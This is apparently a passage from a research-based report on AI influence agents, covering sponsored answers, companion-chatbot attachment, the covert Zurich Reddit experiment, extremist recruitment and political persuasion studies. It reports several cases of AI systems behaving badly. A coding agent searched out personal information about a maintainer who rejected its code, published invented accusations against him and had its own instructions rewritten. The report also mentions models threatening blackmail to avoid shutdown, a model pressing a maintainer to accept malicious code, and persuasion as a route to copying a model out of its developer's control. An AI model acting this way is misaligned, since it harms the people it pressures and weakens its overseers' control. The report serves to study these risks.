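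If OpenAI and Google keep ads out of their answers, their systems are more like the neutral chat in the book experiment, which hardly changed people's choices, than the persuasive one. In September, OpenAI began testing a format that is closer to a sales agent. Its "Sponsored Agents", introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, talk to users who click on an ad. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, the conversation is labelled and separate from the original chat. Users at least know whom the agent works for, although labels made little difference to readers choosing books.

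AI companies will probably be increasingly tempted to sell space inside their assistants' answers. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked people's browsing and found that after an assistant named a brand, users with no recent contact with that brand searched for it and visited its site or a retailer's. The usual method, which credits a sale to the last link clicked, attributed almost none of this traffic to the assistant. The data are observational and include no sales, but they suggest that a mention is valuable to a brand.

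### How small overpayments add up

Suppose a million people ask an assistant which headphones to buy. Two pairs are equally good, but one costs $10 more and its maker pays the assistant's owner. If N people buy headphones, steering moves a share s of them to the expensive pair, and the price difference is d, their total loss is:

N × s × d = 1,000,000 × 10% × $10 = $1 million

Each of the 100,000 buyers loses $10. Most will never learn that an equally good pair was cheaper, and for those who do, complaining would take more than $10 worth of time. The maker of the cheaper pair loses 100,000 sales and has a much better reason to object, but it would first have to find out why it lost them.

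These losses become large when they are repeated across many products. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users made one such purchase a year, they would lose $1.2 billion in total. That is more than all the losses reported in the FBI's 2025 complaints that mentioned AI.

However, nobody has measured s or d. Ten per cent is much less than the 34-point shift in the book experiment, but those readers were not paying, and a visible $10 difference would put some buyers off. Search advertising also steers people already. If it would have moved 4% of buyers anyway, the assistant adds only 6%, or $600,000. Equal total losses can also cause very different harms, since one person who loses $1 million to fraud may be ruined, while 100,000 people who overpay by $10 will hardly feel it.

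### Information, savings and competition

People who think the danger is exaggerated argue first that advertising can tell buyers something useful. In one small example, the foldable-phone test, Google's answer recommended Apple's own cases at $79 and $129, while an ad underneath offered another company's case for $45.99. Advertising also funds access for people who would not or could not subscribe. OpenAI says it helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people, and the advertising revenue works out to roughly a dollar per user per year. Ads need not make the assistant much worse at other tasks either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to insert ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, although such tests do not measure whether a recommended product suits the buyer.

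Agents could also save people money by comparing more sellers than anyone has time for. Maier and his co-authors found that when users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 1.0% of trials instead of 46.9%, and the OpenAI models never did. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but users would have to suspect a bias to think of asking, and a table does not help someone whose assistant is recommending a payday loan.

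A more dependable solution would be an agent that works only for the user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call such agents "agent advocates" and contrast them with agents that platforms control. An advocate could deal with a seller's agent on equal terms. Kapoor and colleagues do not expect the market to supply advocates on its own, because the companies that dominate search and commerce are well placed to control agents too. They therefore call for public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, and for open standards that let different agents work together.

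An assistant that gives bad advice should also lose users to its competitors, and there is some evidence for this. In the last experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of how platforms combine ads and subscriptions, cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad on a product users had asked about reduced their trust in the AI. Platforms that sell subscriptions have a particular reason to protect that trust. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of trust, though an ad can steer people towards bad choices without reducing their trust in ChatGPT.

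But users can only punish manipulation they notice, so competition may eliminate the clumsy kind and reward the subtle kind. Fewer than a quarter of the readers whom a model had persuaded noticed any bias, and people in all the chat groups were more satisfied than those who used the search page. In the companion study, 32.6% of the people who wrote back after a character tried to hold them by force reacted negatively, compared with 4.1% of those who wrote back after a character hinted at something left unsaid, the tactic that kept people longest.

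### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Pushing payday loans on people in financial trouble might meet this test, but getting someone to overpay by $10 probably would not. A regulator could argue that small losses add up to significant harm for a group, which the Act also protects. However, the Act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

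Rosenberg objects in *Worried About AI?* that the Act does not directly address conversational AI and the way it can use people's reactions to persuade them. The Act does require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Most users of assistants already know that, but they may not know who is paying.

An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, deals with payment more directly. It bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content and search results that hide paid ranking. A company that secretly took money to have its assistant recommend a product would probably break it. The directive also prohibits harassment, coercion and undue influence that impair a consumer's freedom of choice. This could apply to some companion apps if a regulator showed that the pressure affected a decision about buying or using the service.

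In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Hiding a paid recommendation could be deceptive. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. Under the commission's policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the headphones example could meet that requirement. But the seller would argue that buyers could have avoided the harm by taking a minute to compare prices. A rival seller could sue under the Lanham Act, which covers false or misleading advertising, but the models in the book experiment seldom needed false statements.

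Retention tactics receive less attention. The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers of online subscriptions to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. That requirement does not apply when a user is only ending a conversation with a companion chatbot. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, but it does not prohibit a chatbot from telling an adult that it will be lonely without them.

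Much steering therefore remains lawful. A clearly labelled sales agent may learn what a customer worries about, say only true things, and dwell on the faults of every rival product. According to Stanford HAI, there are no requirements or standard mechanisms for disclosing that an agent puts its developer's interests before its user's. In Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind* (2026), Rosenberg proposes requiring agents to announce whenever they speak for a sponsor, but would prefer to ban conversational advertising altogether. The results with labelled books suggest that an announcement alone would change few purchases. Salvi and his co-authors suggest separating the software that recommends products from the part of the business that sells promotion, and letting independent auditors inspect the system prompts. Auditors could then find an instruction to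 favour a sponsor without relying on customers to notice its effects.

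## The case that the deepest harm is to relationships and communities

When a customer overpays for headphones, the loss can in principle be calculated. Influence agents can also cause people to lose things that have no price, such as time with friends or confidence that a stranger's story is true. Gausen discusses influence in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a December 2025 talk from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, where Gausen works. The talk's definition of influence is broad enough to include these losses because it covers changes in what people feel as well as in what they do or believe.

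The case for ranking these harms first is that people often decide how to vote, what to buy and whether an offer is a scam by asking somebody they trust. An agent that replaces those people, or makes it harder to know whom to trust, would weaken a protection against every other kind of influence. Isolation and intimidation can also ruin someone's life without changing how they vote or spend.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

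The institute's main evidence on companionship is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second study, 1,506 other people talked to a model once and answered questions again a month later.

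The researchers wanted to vary how hard the model tried to befriend people while changing as little else as possible. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, and found a pattern in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that went with relationship-seeking behaviour. This included joking, showing emotion, claiming lived experience and taking a personal interest in the user. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of this pattern, λ, to its activations:

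steered activations = original activations + λ × relationship-seeking pattern

The model was warmest at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. In a trial run with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with almost no loss of coherence. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five values of λ. They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

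The table compares people who used warm models (λ above 0) with people who used cold ones (λ below 0). Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales.

| | Warm models compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| **How engaging the model was** | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| **How helpful it was** | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| **Feeling understood by it** | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer models |
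| **Sadness when the week's conversations ended** | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer models |
| **Intention to seek AI companionship in future** | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| **Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool** | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| **Mood straight after a conversation** | +2.5 | The lift from warm models faded |

In Gausen's summary, people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Psychologists who study addiction similarly distinguish between wanting something and liking it, and a person can keep wanting a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

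Both halves of the summary need qualification. Ratings of how engaging the warm models were fell by only 0.17 points per session, or about three points out of 100 over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between warm and cold models came from people growing to like the cold models more. The evidence for wanting is mostly what people said about their feelings and plans, and much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

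Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour, at the end of the study, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high for people who had talked to a model for a month as for those who had talked to one only once. But people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so this test supports the idea that attachment grows with use better than the idea that warmth causes it.

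The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45% of them, the largest group. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some people would land in this group through random changes in their answers, so the difference between conditions is more informative than the 23% itself. The researchers express it as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

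number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The number was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. It was 11, or about nine points, for warm models used for emotional conversations, which is closest to what companion apps offer. The first result is fragile because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a test only for an increase. The more usual test, for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.05.

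Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, so the industry was approaching the level that produced the most attachment. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and the warm models had their largest advantage in the first session. A company could therefore create attachment unintentionally, even without the manipulative farewells that some companion apps use.

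### Benefits and rare disasters

Many people already use AI in this way. In the survey before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than dedicated companion apps. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites a Harvard Business Review article that ranks therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

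Some of these users may be better off. Kirk and colleagues cite accounts of AI companions improving mood, offering advice without judgement, reducing loneliness and even easing suicidal thoughts. In their own trial, warm models lifted people's mood straight after a conversation. But after a month, participants with warm models were no better or worse off than those with cold ones on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect on emotional health larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

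Talking about emotional problems did not help either. People who did so ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to a model only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations took the place of something more useful and did not directly harm people. However, they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

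These averages are weak evidence about the people with most to gain. The participants came from the general population and talked for a few minutes a day on topics the researchers assigned. Someone who is housebound, or who has nobody to confide in, may have no better use for that time. But the same person might also talk for hours every night and stop trying to meet anyone, and the trial did not test such heavy use.

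A trial of this size would also probably miss a rare but serious harm. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm, the chance that none of the 2,028 participants would be harmed is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,028, or about 82%, yet the same rate among 100 million users would mean 10,000 people harmed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* page states that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and dangerous behaviour, and families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. Such cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is or how many of those people would have come to harm anyway. The trial also included only adults, while Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

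### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

People who talk to a companion app usually know that it is software, but the members of r/ChangeMyView did not know they were talking to software when a University of Zurich team tested its accounts on them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft paper, describes three versions of the system. One received only the post it was answering. Another also received an inferred profile of the post's author. The third was a model trained on successful older comments, which was meant to pick up the forum's style.

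The team commented on 1,061 posts and discarded the posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. It measured how often a comment earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, and compared this with the rate for replies that people wrote directly to a post's author.

| | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with the author's inferred traits** | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| **AI with the post alone** | 16.8% | 12–23% |
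| **AI trained in the forum's style** | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| **Human replies** | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised accounts did better than about 99% of regular individual commenters. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because each AI comment was the best of sixteen drafts, while the human average includes hasty replies. The team also lost more than half of its posts to deletion, and authors who delete their posts may differ from those who leave them up. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good argument, and the team did not check later whether people's views stayed changed.

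Profiling the users gained the team almost nothing. The difference between 18.0% and 16.8% is far too small to distinguish from chance with roughly 160 posts in each group. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers obtained the profiles by telling a language model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy. The users had not consented and did not know the study existed.

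On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators told members about the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment told a detailed, invented first-person story of statutory rape at 15. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

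The accounts routinely used false stories of this kind in their arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 64.7% of the released comments appealed to direct personal experience and 93.3% contained some disagreement or correction. The agents were more adversarial than people arguing on the same forum, and they claimed authority more often. Readers could not easily have discounted these claims, because they can hardly check whether someone on an anonymous forum is a survivor or a counsellor.

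The moderators objected to the lack of consent, but their broadest complaint was that "community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." The forum bans undisclosed AI, and they described it as "a decidedly human space" whose members had not come to be experimented on. They would have refused permission if the team had asked. They also said that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

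Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group at Cornell University that studies online communities, raises a similar concern. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether the forum's members will still trust that they are not talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. The university behind the experiment first responded that the study had produced important insights and that its risks were minimal. The study's defenders could add that people have always lied on anonymous forums, and that nobody had complained about AI until the moderators revealed the experiment.

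Their reply partly answers the claim that each reader was seriously injured. It is weaker against Gilbert's argument, because distrust can spread much further than the deception that causes it. The team used 34 accounts on a forum with almost four million members, or about one account for every 118,000 members, but anyone who heard the news could start to doubt every personal story there. If one story in a hundred is invented and readers respond by disbelieving them all, they reject 99 true stories for each false one. This hurts real survivors, whom strangers may now suspect of being software. Nobody measured members' trust before and after the experiment, so this harm is plausible but unquantified.

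Two studies help explain why readers cannot solve the problem by being more careful. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people found AI-altered posts just as trustworthy as human ones when nobody told them about the AI. Yet people may care a great deal once they know. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a tool that helps volunteers write replies in online mental health communities. Participants found it useful for writing, but one said that receiving an AI-written reply would be "a violation of trust", and another would take such a reply less seriously. These are the views of a few interviewees, but they suggest that part of the value of a supportive message is that somebody took the trouble to write it, and that an agent's reply could lack this value even if its advice were good.

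The Zurich team never formally published its results. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It also said the committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities in advance. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was considering legal action. The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using their data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

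Other researchers can still study what the accounts wrote, because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. The archive seems incomplete, since it holds 1,532 comments and The Decoder puts the total at 1,783. No reviewers tested the figures in the table, because the university decided to investigate and the researchers decided not to publish.

### Recruitment of vulnerable people

Recruiters for violent groups seek a much larger change than the Zurich accounts, which tried only to earn deltas. They want someone to change their whole life, and usually begin by offering friendship or a sense of belonging. Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which supports the UN Security Council's work on terrorism. The Directorate found that propaganda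 had become part of how terrorist groups operate, helping them to recruit fighters, raise money and govern territory. The groups increasingly approach children and young people through gaming platforms and communities built around shared interests, as well as on social media.

Natalia Gherman, who heads CTED, told the Security Council that recruiters use these spaces to find people's vulnerabilities, and that AI is adding speed, scale and precision. In Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026), she gives no figures for this and no example of an agent recruiting someone by itself. The UN's *10101st Meeting (AM)* records a similar warning from February 2026 that AI is helping to radicalise and recruit young people. These statements are good evidence that officials are worried, but they do not show how much recruitment would have happened without AI.

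Agents may well be useful for extremist recruitment. UN CTED's *Terrorist exploitation of children rapidly evolving, outpacing Member State responses* describes "funnel strategies", a term borrowed from marketing, where a business attracts many people and leads the most interested through a series of steps. As in romance scams, most of the work is in early conversations, many with people who will drop out. An extremist group with cheap agents could keep recruiting even if it failed with thousands of teenagers for each one who joined, and even a single recruit might go on to kill people.

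Recruiters also need to know whom to approach. Anthropic reports an operation that profiled Uyghurs in Syria for financial stress and family separation. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China, and those abroad may have relatives they cannot contact. Someone who knows that a man is in debt and cut off from his children knows what to offer him and how to threaten him. Such profiling can cause harm even if a human makes the approach, because the hard part, finding the few people under the most pressure, is already done.

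In other cases the targets may supply the information themselves. In the companionship trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, well above their scores for the other signs of attachment, and was high even with the cold models. Gausen also describes studies of 16,000 people who played games of deception with AI systems. The players had a reason to keep information from any partner that was an AI, yet the systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. Less is at stake in a game than when someone has a debt or a missing relative, but people in distress may be more eager to talk.

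### A coding agent attacks a volunteer

Somebody wanted the influence in each of these cases, but in February 2026 an agent attacked a man's reputation apparently without anyone having asked it to. The target, Scott Shambaugh, describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts that programmers download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, and matplotlib's maintainers require that a human who understands the code be involved in each one.

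An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the request under this rule. The agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including that "research is weaponizable" and that blog posts create a permanent record.

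MJ Rathbun's job was to contribute code, not to change anyone's mind, but it turned to public shaming when a person stood in its way. The case is important despite its small direct effect. If agents can use social pressure to pursue ordinary goals, this kind of harm can occur without anyone setting out to persuade, and a safeguard that checks what operators ask for would not catch it.

The attack failed to make Shambaugh accept the code, and the agent later apologised and went on submitting changes to other projects. But Shambaugh thinks the same method would work today against the right person, such as someone with a secret to hide. He also worries that an employer's AI system might find the post, treat it as true and report that he is prejudiced. An automated attack on one person would be much smaller than harassment by a swarm, but it may be enough to make a volunteer who works in public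 stop.

Shambaugh describes in a later post how the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article on the affair, which contained quotes that an AI had made up. Nobody had aimed the false quotes at him, but he had to correct them, and the grievance they concerned was also made up.

### How much the operator was involved

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from different companies. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and said they had not commissioned the post or read it before it appeared.

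This account comes from an unidentified operator with a reason to play down their part. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a great deal of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents to which MJ Rathbun was connected, came from people posing as agents. A person could have written the attack or asked for it, although the operator's story also fits how people use OpenClaw, the free software that ran the agent. As Shambaugh points out, many start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done.

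Even if the operator told the truth and nobody requested the attack, human decisions contributed to it. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file, and this one included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a statement quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines, and suspected that the file had drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. So the operator gave an agent public accounts, let it rewrite its own instructions and did not check what it published.

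Shambaugh compares the incident with tests at Anthropic in 2025, in which models threatened to reveal extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic described those scenarios as contrived and extremely unlikely. MJ Rathbun, operating outside any laboratory, searched for material about a person who had frustrated its goal and used what it found against him, though it did not blackmail anyone.

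A more dangerous version of the same conflict arose in a 2026 UK test, when a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A maintainer who gave in would pass the code to everyone who installed the software, almost none of whom would have spoken to the agent. Gausen argues that safety researchers should pay more attention to influence because many of the worst things an AI system might do, such as copying itself out of a company's control, could depend on persuading one person to help.

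## How far a conversation with AI changes beliefs and actions

Persuading one person is the part of an influence agent's work that researchers can test most easily. They tell a model what to argue in a chat with a stranger, then measure how the person's beliefs or actions change. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments, mostly on political questions. Sceptics such as Simon mainly doubt that the effects would hold outside an experiment.

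### How the experiments work

Participants usually begin by rating how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. The treatment group talks with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement, while the control group talks with a model about something unrelated. Everybody then rates the statement again. This second rating is the outcome, and the effect of the conversation is:

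effect = average outcome in the treatment group − average outcome in the control group

If the treatment group ends at 59 and the control group at 50, the effect is nine percentage points. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should differ only slightly in age, politics or anything else. The control group therefore shows how the treatment group's answers would have changed without the treatment, including any change from answering the same question twice.

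On an agreement scale, an effect of nine points may mean everybody moved a little or a few people moved a long way. For a yes-or-no question, it means nine more people in every hundred said yes. Some researchers instead report the effect in standard deviations, which compare it with how widely people's answers vary.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and their average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the effect larger. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed closely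 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Change in the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation instead of a 200-word message** | +2.9 to +3.6 pp | – |
| **Ten times the computing power in training** | +1.6 pp | Larger models were more accurate if trained in the same way |
| **Reward model, added to downloadable models** | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| **Reward model, added to commercial models** | +0.6 pp | – |
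| **March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version** | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| **Instruction to use facts and evidence** | +2.3 pp | −16 pp for the newer GPT-4o |
| **Personal information about the participant** | +0.4 pp | – |

The reward model is a form of post-training, the adaptation of a model after it has learned to produce language. It was trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the main model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. The Zurich team's software similarly chose among sixteen comments for Reddit. This selection raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

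Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Model size mattered less, since the researchers' estimates imply that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, slightly less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. An operator with little money could therefore build a persuasive agent without using the leading companies' models, and would avoid those companies' safeguards.

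Personal information added less than one point however the researchers used it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the Zurich team gained almost nothing from profiling. These results suggest that an agent does not need a detailed file on someone to win an argument with them. Choosing whom to approach matters more to a fraudster or a recruiter, but these experiments provide little evidence about using profiles for that purpose, because the researchers had already found the participants.

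Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two techniques from the study of human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on patient, non-judgemental conversation.

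The models' claims were accurate 81% of the time overall, but the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate only 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts. The false claims do not seem to be why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones.

The researchers also estimated that setting every feature for maximum persuasion would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations of this kind contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. Fact-checking would not remove every problem, because arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, one of the senior researchers,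 points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Results from newer models cast some doubt on the importance of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The prompt made the Claude and Grok models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without the prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to do something concrete, such as phoning their representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. This is only a correlation, since a model may make such appeals mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

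### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that campaigned for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. These chats moved support for the candidates by two to three points on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

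They also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often participants chose a candidate after talking to a model that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the opponent.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate further to the left** | Harris, +3.1 pp | Carney, +8.4 pp | Trzaskowski, +9.5 pp |
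| **Candidate further to the right** | Trump, +2.2 pp | Poilievre, +9.8 pp | Nawrocki, +6.3 pp |

These figures combine the effects of persuasion in two opposite directions, so a single campaign should expect a smaller effect. In the United States, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a chat with the pro-Harris model, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a chat with the pro-Trump model. Nobody checked how the participants voted.

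The differences between the contests fit the sceptics' view that settled loyalties are hard to shift. The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where most people already had firm views of both candidates. They were much larger, above ten points on the 100-point scale, in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where few voters had a party label to guide them. Political agents may therefore be most persuasive in referendums and in contests between little-known candidates.

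Facts mattered here too. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a chat with a model that could argue freely for him, but by only 2.5 points when the model was told to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The accuracy scores may be unreliable, though, because another AI model assigned them and sometimes graded opinions as if they were factual claims. For example, it gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity.

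### From opinions to actions

An operator usually wants people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, that tested whether a model could get people to sign real petitions. The participants were 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked with a model that tried to get them to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. The control group talked about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

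The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The second experiment used different models and strategies and some different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation rather than switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, they were 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation over the alternatives. In a task where people could click up to 100 times to raise money, they clicked 2.3 more times, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

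The researchers then compared different versions of the AI and found little correlation between how much a version raised support for a petition and how many extra signatures it collected. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. If changing minds leads to action, the versions that raised support the most should also have collected the most extra signatures.

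There were too few versions of the AI to rule out a real connection. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Both correlations are also across versions rather than individual people, so a person whose mind changed may still have been more likely to sign.

The results for the separate strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 20.6 points when the model led people through a series of small commitments, by 21.2 when it got them to plan when and how they would act, and by 23.7 when it could combine all the techniques. In both experiments, the versions that people said taught them the most changed opinions more but did not produce more signatures.

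The likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Another statistic is unlikely to change the opinion of someone who already thinks the electoral system is unfair, but she may never have got round to signing anything, and a prompt to sign during the conversation removes that obstacle. An opponent may find the same statistics persuasive and become less hostile, but still be unwilling to sign. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation, and changing people's opinions persuasion.

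This distinction weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Lifelong party loyalty makes it hard to win over the other side, but it also gives a campaign millions of sympathisers to mobilise. In the American election experiment, the effect on mobilisation was small. A model that praised a candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100 among that candidate's supporters and hardly changed it among people who preferred the opponent. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Lin and colleagues found no significant overall effect on turnout intentions in Canada, and in Poland intentions rose only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

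The petition results are also relevant to sales and fraud, because they show that a short conversation can lead people to act immediately without changing their beliefs much. But signing a petition takes a few seconds and the donations were worth pennies, so we cannot infer from these results how many people would hand over their savings.

### How long the effects last

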